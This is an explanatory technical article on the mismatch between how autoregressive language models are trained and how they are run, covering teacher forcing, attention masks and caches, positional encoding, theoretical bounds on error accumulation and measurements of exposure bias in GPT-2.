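# Training-inference discrepancy in autoregressive models: mismatched context, positions and cached states

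## How autoregressive models are trained and run, and where the two can differ

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one piece at a time, conditioning each piece on the ones before it. The large language models behind chatbots work this way, as do many systems that generate speech, video or recommendations. The pieces are called tokens; in text, a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers train the model on existing sequences, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) until it predicts each next token well. Running the trained model is called inference.

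A training-inference discrepancy is any systematic difference between the contexts a model receives in training and in use. In training, the model may predict each token from correct preceding text, while in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Training may also let the model use tokens that a running system would already have dropped from memory, or the two stages may number the tokens differently. Neural networks can do much worse on inputs unlike their training inputs, and each output becomes part of the next input, so a small difference can affect output much later in the sequence.

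The four-token sequence *Paris is in France* illustrates how training and inference can differ. *Paris* is the prompt, and the model has to produce the other three tokens.

### Log loss and teacher forcing

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence into a product of next-token predictions:

$$P(\text{is, in, France} \mid \text{Paris}) = P(\text{is} \mid \text{Paris}) \times P(\text{in} \mid \text{Paris is}) \times P(\text{France} \mid \text{Paris is in})$$

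The rule is exact. It assumes nothing about which earlier tokens matter. Suppose the model assigns the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The product is 0.16, and its negative logarithm, the log loss, is 0.69 + 0.92 + 0.22 = 1.83, or about 0.61 per token. In general, for a prompt $X$ and a target sequence $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

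$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

summed over all training sequences. It does so by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Every factor in the product conditions on the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. The model gave *in* only a 40% chance, but training still computes the next prediction from *Paris is in*. Teacher forcing follows directly from the chain rule. It is also fast, because the whole sentence is available in advance and one pass through the network can score all three predictions.

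During generation, the model produces a distribution over next tokens, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The model therefore conditions on its own outputs as well as the prompt (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that one wrong token can put a model in a state that training never produced, which leads to further mistakes. They were writing about recurrent networks, which compress the past into a single state vector, but their argument does not depend on that compression.

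If a model's predictions matched the data exactly, its own sentences would follow the same distribution as the training sentences, so teacher forcing would do no harm. Real models are imperfect, and there is a body of theory on how fast their errors grow.

Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. At each training step, the model randomly receives either the correct previous token or one it generated itself, and the odds shift towards its own tokens as training goes on. On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4, a score for overlap with human-written captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start matches real use most closely, but it lowered the score to 11.2, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to the task being too hard to learn that way.

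### Attention, the mask and the cache

Most current language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced in 2017. Tokens in a transformer exchange information only through attention. Each token $i$ has a vector $x_i$, and an attention layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query of one token, compared with the key of another, settles how much the first draws on the second. The value is the content that it draws. For keys of dimension $d_k$,

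$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ for each token add up to one. $M$ is the attention mask, the rule that says which positions each position may attend to. In a causal mask, the kind that autoregressive models use, it looks like this for the four tokens:

| Token doing the reading | *Paris* | *is* | *in* | *France* |
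|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paris* | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| *is* | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| *in* | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| *France* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero. Without the mask, the prediction made at *in* could use *France*, and the model would learn to copy the answer. If the scores in the row for *in* are 2 for *Paris*, 0 for *is* and 1 for *in* itself, the weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

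A model stacks many such layers (12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025), so information can also reach a token indirectly. In the first layer, *is* draws on *Paris*. In the second, *in* draws on *is*, whose vector now contains some information from *Paris*. Visibility, the set of earlier tokens or states that a token can draw on, therefore includes those that reach it through other tokens, and a mask that blocks the direct route may leave the indirect one open.

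During generation, tokens arrive one at a time. When *in* arrives, the keys and values of *Paris* and *is* do not change, because the mask prevents them from depending on later tokens. The software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and computes a query, key and value only for the new token. Apart from rounding, the result is identical to that of a full masked pass, so a complete cache creates no discrepancy. However, many systems evict old entries when long sequences fill memory, and the missing entries can create one.

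### Two ways of encoding position

Attention by itself makes little use of token order. A single layer would give the same output at *in* for *Paris is in* as for *is Paris in*, because it sums over the same three tokens. Each token therefore needs a position index, a number giving its place in the sequence.

The simplest method is a learned table with one vector for each position up to some maximum. The model adds the vector for position 1 to the vector for *Paris*, the vector for position 2 to the vector for *is*, and so on. Jurafsky and Martin warn that early positions get plenty of training examples but positions near the limit get fewer, so the later vectors may be poorly trained. However, they note that developers of large models usually pack documents together until the window is full, so every row gets used. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, says that a position that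 never occurred in training has no reliable vector at all.

Vaswani and colleagues found that a learned table of position vectors and fixed sine and cosine waves gave nearly identical quality on machine translation. They chose the waves because these might extend to sequences longer than those in training. Li cautions in a survey that a formula that gives a vector for any position does not make the rest of the network able to use that vector.

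Rotary position encoding (RoPE) now does this job in many language models. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, started from a requirement, that the product of a query and a key should depend on position only through the distance between the two tokens, and worked out a function that satisfies it. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position index. At position $p$, a pair $(x, y)$ turns into

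$$\big(x\cos p\theta - y\sin p\theta,\;\; x\sin p\theta + y\cos p\theta\big)$$

The pair keeps its length, and its direction shifts by $p\theta$. The product of two pairs is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. So for a query pair with length $|q|$ and direction $\phi_q$ at position $m$, and a key pair with length $|k|$ and direction $\phi_k$ at position $n$, the product after rotation is

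$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big((\phi_q + m\theta) - (\phi_k + n\theta)\big) = |q|\,|k|\cos\big(\phi_q - \phi_k + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

The result depends on the two positions only through their difference, $m-n$. In a vector of $d$ numbers, the $i$-th pair rotates at the rate $\theta_i = 10000^{-2(i-1)/d}$.

For the first pair, $\theta = 1$, so the key of *Paris*, at position 1, turns by 1 radian and the query of *in*, at position 3, turns by 3 radians. If both start as (1, 0), their dot product is cos 2, or −0.42. Moving the whole sentence 100 places along changes the angles to 101 and 103 but leaves the dot product the same. If a bug numbers *in* as 4 and leaves *Paris* at 1, the dot product becomes cos 3, or −0.99, and the attention score changes even though the words are the same. Distances longer than any in training are a separate problem, because some pairs then reach angles that never occurred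 in training.

### Differences in content, visibility and position

In training, the last prediction always starts from *Paris is in*. In use, once the model has produced *Paris is*, six in ten samples continue with a word other than *in*. Many of these continuations are harmless, because *Paris is the* and *Paris is beautiful* must both be common in any large body of text. *Paris is is* would be rare, and a model that has produced it must continue from it. Exposure bias is the usual name for this mismatch and the errors that result.

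**Visibility.** If the cache has room for only two tokens, the software has evicted *Paris* by the time *in* arrives, and the third row of the mask is effectively −∞, 0, 0, −∞. The weights must still add up to one, so *is* rises from 0.09 to 0.27 and *in* from 0.24 to 0.73. The layer now outputs a blend of the two remaining contributions that it may never have produced in training. In higher layers, the cached entries for *is* still contain any information it received from *Paris* earlier.

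The gap can also arise when training provides a state that does not exist yet during generation. Some systems speed up generation with a draft module, a small network that proposes several next tokens for a larger model to check. Suppose it proposes *in* and then *France* before the larger model has processed *in*. It must propose *France* without the larger model's internal state for *in*, which has not been computed. In training, a full pass over the sentence has already computed every state, and a careless setup will give the draft module the state for *in*.

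A position mismatch changes the tokens' position numbers but not the tokens themselves or which ones are visible. A server that handles several prompts together pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If it puts two dummies in front and counts them, *Paris* moves from position 1 to 3 and *in* from 3 to 5. A model with a learned position table then adds the wrong vectors. Rotary attention is unaffected when all the tokens move by the same amount, but it is affected when only some of them move. Li points out that caches usually store keys already rotated, so the software has to keep the same number for each token through prompt processing, generation, padding and sliding windows.

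These differences often occur together. If a system evicts *is* and then renumbers the remaining tokens to close the gap, it changes both which tokens *in* can attend to and the distance between *in* and *Paris* in the numbering.

In reinforcement learning for language models, "training-inference mismatch" usually means that the generating and training software load the same parameters but assign different probabilities to the same token, because they differ in rounding and low-level code. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) showed, by eliminating the mismatch, that it can ruin a training run. This problem differs from the ones above because the context is the same in generation and training.

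### Unfamiliar input and missing information

Training minimises the average log loss over training contexts, so a context that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient. The position table is the extreme case, because if no training sequence reaches position 5,000, training never adjusts row 5,000, which keeps essentially its random initial values. By contrast, every sequence trains the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. What they learn often carries over to new contexts, which is necessary because almost any long prompt is new. But the training loss only covered the combinations of tokens, weights and angles that came up. Good results on those combinations are weak evidence of how well a learned component does on others, so its performance there has to be measured.

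A model may do worse in use because the context is unfamiliar, or because it no longer contains information the prediction needs. Suppose the training text mentions Paris, Rome, Madrid and Berlin equally often, always in the form *Paris is in France*. With the city visible, a good model's loss on the country is close to zero. If the city is hidden, the best any predictor can do is give each country a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. A model trained only with the city visible may do worse. If it puts 0.97 on *Germany* and 0.01 on each of the others, its average loss is 3.46. Of that, 1.39 comes from the missing city, and the remaining 2.1 or so comes from the model handling an unfamiliar context badly.

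The split holds in general. If $Y$ is the next token and $V$ the part of the context that is still visible,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(Y \mid V)\big] = H(Y \mid V) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid V)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid V)\big)\Big]$$

The first term, the conditional entropy, is the lowest loss achievable from $V$, and hiding context can never lower it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions are from the best possible given $V$. Unfamiliar input raises this divergence above its level on familiar input.

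Training the model with the city hidden could remove the 2.1 caused by unfamiliarity, but not the 1.39 caused by missing information. Keeping the city in the cache fixes both. Experiments can help tell the two causes apart. Renumbering the tokens while keeping their order and leaving them all visible removes almost no information, so any resulting loss is mostly due to unfamiliarity. If a loss persists after thorough retraining under the restricted view, missing information is the more likely cause.

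Self-generated text can go wrong in either way. If a model writing about the French capital mistakenly produces *Rome is in*, the context is familiar and *Italy* is the right continuation. The answer is still wrong because the context contains *Rome* instead of *Paris*, which would have led to *France*.

Experiments rarely separate the two this cleanly, and a change in training can improve results for a third reason, by reducing overfitting. Bengio and colleagues also tried scheduled sampling on sentence parsing, where it raised the F1 score, a measure of parsing accuracy, from 86.54 to 88.08. Because they had only 40,000 training examples, they could not tell whether the method had narrowed the gap between training and use or had reduced overfitting.

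## What theory proves about errors that build up during generation

Most of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying recorded demonstrations. Teacher forcing is imitation learning applied to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whatever process wrote the training sequences. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, so a language model is a policy. The horizon is the number of steps.

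### Quadratic growth with the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on errors that grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ on an average share $\epsilon$ of steps when the expert's own behaviour determines the states. This is the error rate that teacher forcing measures. Suppose too that each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

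$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Until the policy first disagrees with the expert, it stays in the expert's states, and its chances of disagreeing there add up to at most $T\epsilon$ over the whole run. After a disagreement, it may reach states that never occurred in training, where $\epsilon$ does not limit its errors, so in the worst case it incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most $T$ steps remain, so the bound is $T \cdot T\epsilon = T^2\epsilon$.

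The bound is tight, according to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes over $T$ generated tokens is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

A model that has to repeat the previous bit at every step, and accidentally flips it with probability $\epsilon$, makes exactly this many mistakes. Each term is the chance that output $t$ is wrong. One accident makes every later output wrong until another accident flips the bit back. For $\epsilon = 0.001$:

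| Tokens | Expected mistakes, teacher forcing | Expected mistakes, generation | $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Increasing the sequence length from 10 tokens to 100 multiplies the number of mistakes in generation by about 86. Growth slows beyond 100 tokens because a bit that has flipped many times is still right half the time.

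This is the worst case, a task in which the policy never recovers from an error. Ross and colleagues also give a milder bound, $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u = 2$, then 100 steps at $\epsilon = 0.001$ add at most 0.2 to the total cost. In the copying task, an expert would go on copying the wrong bit, so $u$ is about $T$ and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$.

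DAgger is designed to make the policy's error rate low in the states the policy itself reaches. It runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in every state reached, adds the answers to the training data, retrains and repeats. Scheduled sampling also feeds a model its own tokens during training, but no expert supplies the right next token. The training target is still the next word of the original sentence, even when the model's own word has made that a poor continuation.

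### The $(1-e)^n$ argument

A simpler and widely cited argument concerns the chance that a long output contains no fatal error at all. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called autoregressive language models "doomed". He let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers, so that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

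$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At a per-token error rate of $e = 1\%$, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of a correct answer falls to one half at about 70 tokens when $e = 1\%$ and at about 700 when $e = 0.1\%$. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

According to Miranda, the formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error is ever repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

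LeCun's argument does not need errors to be independent. His slide shows the correct answers as a smaller tree inside the tree of all token sequences. By the chain rule, the probability of still being inside the smaller tree after $n$ tokens is exactly $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$, where $e_t$ is the chance of leaving at step $t$ for an output that has stayed inside until then. If we count answers that make a mistake and then correct it as correct, they also belong to the smaller tree. The argument does need $e_t$ not to shrink as the output gets longer. If it shrinks fast enough, the product levels off above zero. Exposure bias has little bearing on this result, since the formula ignores whatever the model does after leaving the smaller tree.

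Critics have mostly attacked the idea that errors are final. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that models that reason in writing before answering can revise a wrong result, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests modelling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track. If a model goes off track with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, the chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$. With $e = 1\%$ and $r = 10\%$, that is 91%, however long the output. Without recovery, the chance of still being on track after 1,000 steps is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The copying task is the same chain with $r = e$, which is why half its outputs end up wrong. Miranda proposes fitting the curves with and without recovery to the success rates of models that work with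 a verifier, a program such as a proof checker that rejects invalid steps. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives an upper bound on accumulated error for tasks where output tokens depend only on nearby ones, and a lower bound for tasks where the dependence is dense.

Another objection is that tokens are not equally important. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and context largely settle:

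$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

In one cited measurement, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended on distant context. Unequal importance among tokens changes little by itself. If a 100-token answer has one expected error in total, it is correct 37% of the time when the risk is even across all tokens, and 35% of the time when the risk falls entirely on 9 key tokens, at 11% each.

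The share of correct answers depends on how the number of key tokens, $k$, grows with output length $n$. At 1,000 tokens, a constant 9% share means 90 key tokens and almost no correct answers. If $k$ grows with the square root of $n$, 3.5% of answers are correct. If it grows with the logarithm, 20% are, and if it stays at 9, 35% are. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, but a 9% share does not show this, and a constant share would contradict it. They acknowledge that $k$ and the two error rates have not yet been measured together on a single benchmark.

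Another commenter on the LessWrong post offered a version of LeCun's argument that does not need $e$. If a model's next-token probabilities differ from the true ones, the true distribution can assign its typical outputs exponentially lower probability than real text as they get longer. The post's author accepted the mathematics but replied that an improbable text can still make sense. This reply seems right, since two people with slightly different writing habits would diverge in the same way.

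### Log loss when the model class contains the true distribution

The quadratic bound is derived from the share of wrong steps, but language models train on log loss. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training on log loss makes a large difference. They assume realizability, meaning that the class $\Pi$ of models available to training contains the expert. Training picks the model with the lowest total log loss on $n$ expert sequences, which is the one that gives the complete sequences the highest probability.

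They measure the gap between two distributions over whole sequences by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(P,Q) = \sum_{o}\Big(\sqrt{P(o)}-\sqrt{Q(o)}\Big)^2$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no sequence in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the trained model's sequences and the expert's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The horizon does not appear. For a deterministic expert, and a total reward per sequence between 0 and $R$, the trained model $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the expert by

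$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward. With a million candidate models, $\delta = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and 10,000 training sequences, the shortfall is at most 0.014, whether the sequences have 100 tokens or 100,000.

The proof compares complete sequences. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the expert and the learner disagree at least once when both choose an action in every state along a sequence. The lost reward is at most $R\rho$, because a sequence without a disagreement loses nothing, and $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. The value of $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the learner generates the states, because the probability that they agree throughout is a product that is symmetric in the two policies. The classical argument bounds $\rho$ by summing $T$ per-step error rates, but log loss is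 measured on whole sequences and so gives a bound on $\rho$ without that sum.

If every step can earn up to 1 point, $R$ equals the horizon and the shortfall can grow linearly with the horizon. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm improves on this in general, even one that can consult the expert during training, as DAgger does. Consulting the expert can still help with particular tasks. In one two-step task they construct, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a learner that can consult the expert needs little data to learn to correct itself at the second step.

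Text has many acceptable continuations, so its expert is random. For random experts, the main term of the bound is of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. Since $\sigma$ is at most $R$, the bound does not depend on the horizon when $R$ is fixed. However, halving the shortfall takes about four times as many sequences, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert. If every step earns reward, the number of sequences needed can grow with the square of the horizon.

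These bounds show how error depends on the horizon, but they are much less informative about actual error rates. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so the deterministic bound guarantees nothing with fewer than about 90 billion training sequences. The class $\Pi$ must also not grow with the horizon. Transformers mostly meet this condition because they use the same parameters at every position, though a learned position table is an exception.

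Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, which guarantees realizability. The shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon in a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but it did grow in a language task that required closing open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer bracket sequences, and support the explanation with a rough measure of complexity based on the network's weights.

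### When no model in the class is exact

No practical model class is likely to contain the exact process that wrote the text on the internet. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study what happens when the class misses the true distribution, a situation called misspecification. Let OPT be the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution and the closest model in the class. They look for training methods that guarantee

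$$D^2(\hat P, P^*) \le C \cdot \text{OPT} + (\text{an error that vanishes with more data})$$

where $\hat P$ and $P^*$ are the sequence distributions of the trained model and the expert. If $C$ is a constant, long sequences cause no extra trouble. For ordinary log loss, $C$ can be proportional to the horizon $H$ even when every model in the class gives reasonable probabilities. With OPT at 0.0001 and sequences of 1,000 tokens, training may select a model whose distance is around 0.1, up to constants.

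Log loss has no upper limit, so a sequence that a model gives almost no probability can add an enormous loss, while its contribution to the Hellinger distance can never exceed a small multiple of its true probability. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that $C$ is at most of order $H \log W/\delta$ if the true probability of a token is never more than $W$ times the probability that a model in the class gives it. Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. A cross-validation step that takes little compute removes the $1/\delta$.

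An existing statistical method, the $\rho$-estimator, can achieve a constant $C$ in principle. It compares each model in the class with every other model and picks the one that does best against its strongest alternative. It scores each training sequence with a function that stays between −1 and 1, so no single sequence can dominate the comparison. However, it has to optimise over pairs of models, which makes it impractical for large classes.

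Changing the loss at each token cannot do as well. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any learner that builds its model one position at a time, choosing the model for position $h$ based on the true distribution up to that position and its own earlier choices. In some cases, such a learner has $C$ of order $H$ even if it knows those true probabilities exactly. They call this limit the next-token prediction barrier. The proof turns learning into a game in which the learner has to keep its choices consistent across positions.

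The barrier is weaker evidence about real systems than its name suggests. Unlike a transformer, the construction has separate parameters for every position, and its OPT is $2^{-H}$. At 100 tokens that is about $10^{-30}$, so even a hundredfold increase would be too small to observe. Rohatgi and colleagues note the tiny OPT as a caveat and leave finding a stronger construction as an open problem.

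They also ask whether a quite different algorithm could be both fast and accurate, using the autoregressive linear model, which scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of fixed features. If it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, a standard assumption in cryptography, then no polynomial-time algorithm can keep $C$ below every fixed power of $\max(d,H)$, where $d$ is the number of features. This result does not rule out a $C$ of around $\sqrt{H}$. When there are only two possible tokens, learning blocks of $K$ tokens together reduces $C$ to order $H/K$, but the time required grows exponentially with $K$.

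### Amplification without exposure bias

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) show in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* that log loss can amplify errors even without exposure bias. In their example, the model uses one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for every prompt and position. The correct output is a run of $H$ ones for one prompt in $H$ and fair coin flips for the rest. The model produces a one with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ after the rare prompt and $\sigma(\theta/\sqrt{H})$ after the common ones, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

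At $\theta = 0$ the model flips fair coins everywhere, which is exactly right for all but one prompt in $H$. At $\theta = 1$ it still almost never produces the run of ones, and after a common prompt 100 flips now give 52.5 ones on average instead of 50. Working out the numbers gives:

| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss per sequence, $H$ = 100 | 69.31 | 69.06 |
| Squared Hellinger distance, $H$ = 100 | 0.020 | 0.081 |
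| Squared Hellinger distance, $H$ = 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.062 |

Minimizing log loss selects $\theta = 1$. This choice lowers the loss by 0.38 on each of the rare prompt's $H$ tokens, which outweighs the slight increase in loss on each common sequence. At 100 tokens, $\theta = 1$ is about 4 times as far from the truth as $\theta = 0$, and at 10,000 tokens it is about 300 times as far.

The tokens in this example do not depend on one another. The model predicts the same probabilities whether its input contains the correct earlier tokens or its own, so training and generation do not differ. The amplification remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A decline in quality with length therefore does not by itself establish exposure bias, and feeding this model its own tokens in training would change nothing.

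Jiang and colleagues then ask how much of the amplification a fast algorithm can avoid if it has to return a model from the class, which they call proper learning. They study autoregressive linear models with two possible tokens and bounded parameters and features, and they place no restriction on the true distribution. Their polynomial-time algorithm achieves

$$D^2(\hat P, P^*) \le \varepsilon + C' \min\{d, \sqrt{H}\}\cdot \text{OPT}$$

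where $C'$ is a universal constant and $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more data. At 10,000 tokens and with many features, the factor is of order 100 instead of 10,000. The algorithm does not contradict the next-token barrier, because it fits one shared parameter to whole sequences and does not build the model position by position.

The square root comes from balancing two errors. A few sequences that the best model fits badly can pull the gradient in the wrong direction, so the algorithm reduces their weight. This also weakens the gradient signal, which the algorithm restores by adding a fraction $\tau$ of the unweighted gradient. If the badly fitted sequences have total probability $\alpha$, the errors are of order $\alpha/\tau$ and $\tau H\alpha$. They are equal at $\tau = 1/\sqrt{H}$, where each is $\sqrt{H}\,\alpha$. If $d$ is smaller than $\sqrt{H}$, the algorithm instead fits many combinations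 of data blocks, some of which are likely to contain no badly fitted sequences, and selects a good fit.

Jiang and colleagues' lower bound shows that $\sqrt{H}$ is the best possible factor, up to a constant, when the algorithm has to work for every number of features. Assuming NP ⊄ BPP (randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP), no polynomial-time proper learner achieves a factor below a certain constant times $\sqrt{H}$. The proof starts from Label Cover, the problem of labelling the vertices of a graph so that every edge's constraint holds. It is hard to distinguish graphs that have such a labelling from graphs where every labelling fails on most edges. The proof encodes the graph in a learning problem whose parameters act as labels. If a good labelling exists, some parameter fits closely. If none exists, every parameter makes a small error on a constant share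 of prompts, and over $H$ tokens these errors shift the number of ones by about one standard deviation. A learner with a much smaller factor could therefore tell the two kinds of graph apart.

The lower bound does not cover learners that can return a model outside the class. Jiang and colleagues note that such a model could easily fit their hard examples, but it is not known whether efficient learners of this kind can beat $\sqrt{H}$ in general. Neither result covers neural networks that learn their own features.

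### When the mask or the numbering changes

All these theorems assume that the model computes the same function in training and in use. It can draw on the same earlier positions under the same numbering, and only the tokens themselves can differ. A system that trains with full visibility and then evicts old tokens breaks this assumption, because it generates from a different policy. Call the trained model's distribution over sequences $\hat P$ and the running system's $\tilde P$. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

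$$D(\tilde P, P^*) \le D(\tilde P, \hat P) + D(\hat P, P^*)$$

If the class contains the true distribution, more data shrinks the distance from $\hat P$ to $P^*$ for sequences of any length. None of these theorems bounds the distance from $\tilde P$ to $\hat P$. More data of the same kind need not reduce this distance. It can also grow with the length of the output, because eviction can change every prediction made after the cache fills up.

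## Measurements of language models continuing their own output

The theorems allow a model with error rate $\epsilon$ on correct text to accumulate a total error anywhere from about $T\epsilon$ to $T^2\epsilon$ over $T$ generated tokens. Only measurement can show where a real model falls in this range. The usual experiment compares how well a trained model continues correct text with how well it continues its own output.

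### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) expressed this comparison as a percentage in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. Their method needs a second model $p$ as the expert, because a text shows only which token came next, not how likely the alternatives were. The error of the tested model $q$ at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its next-token distribution from the expert's.

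Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, set out the calculation step by step. First, $q$ writes sequences from its own output. Adding up its average error at each of the first $l$ positions gives the accumulated regret $R(l)$. Next, $p$ writes the prefixes, and the average error of $q$ per position on these is $\epsilon(l)$. If the source of the context made no difference, the total would be $l\,\epsilon(l)$. The excess accumulated error is whatever lies above that, as a share of it:

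$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

Suppose two tokens are generated after the prompt *Paris*. For the first, the expert gives *is* a probability of 0.9 and *was* 0.1, while the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. For the second, suppose the divergence is 0.05 after *Paris is* and 0.45 after *Paris was*, because the model has learned the common wording better.

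| | Expert writes the prefix | Model writes the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Second token | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.090 | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.130 |
| Total | 0.127 | 0.167 |

The excess is 0.040/0.127, or about 32%, entirely because the model reaches its weak spot twice as often as the expert does. If the model had given *was* a probability of only 0.05, it would have reached the weak spot less often than the expert, and the excess would have been about −18%.

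Arora and colleagues treat $l\,\epsilon(l)$ as the least error possible and $l^2\epsilon(l)$ as the most. Neither limit is guaranteed. The excess can fall below the lower limit because it can be negative, as in the example. The theorem behind the upper limit assumes a cost of at most 1 per step, but the divergence has no maximum.

### Accumulation in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, released in 2019. Their expert was a GPT-2 model trained further on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They gave the tested model 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and let it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens.

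The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the accumulated regret grew faster than linearly. Arora and colleagues call this growth near-quadratic, but the excess was modest. At 512 tokens it was 70%, which makes the total error 1.7 times what it would be without accumulation. In the worst case, the total would be 512 times the error without accumulation.

The excess also depended on how tokens were chosen. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, and beam search keeps the five highest-scoring partial sequences at each step. Sampling draws at random from the model's distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens that distribution. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$.

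| Rule | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.8% | 0.16 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 35.4% | 0.17 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39.4% | 0.19 |
| Top-p, p = 0.94 | 48.7% | 0.22 |
| Greedy search | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 69.7% | 0.81 |

Human text scored 0.03 on the same repetition measure. The rule for choosing each token does not affect the per-step error $\epsilon$, which is measured only on the expert's text, so Arora and colleagues argue that accumulated error explains the differences in quality. They add that perplexity, the standard score based on average log loss, does not capture this accumulation. Its correlation with per-step error was 0.9997, but its correlation with regret per token was only 0.40.

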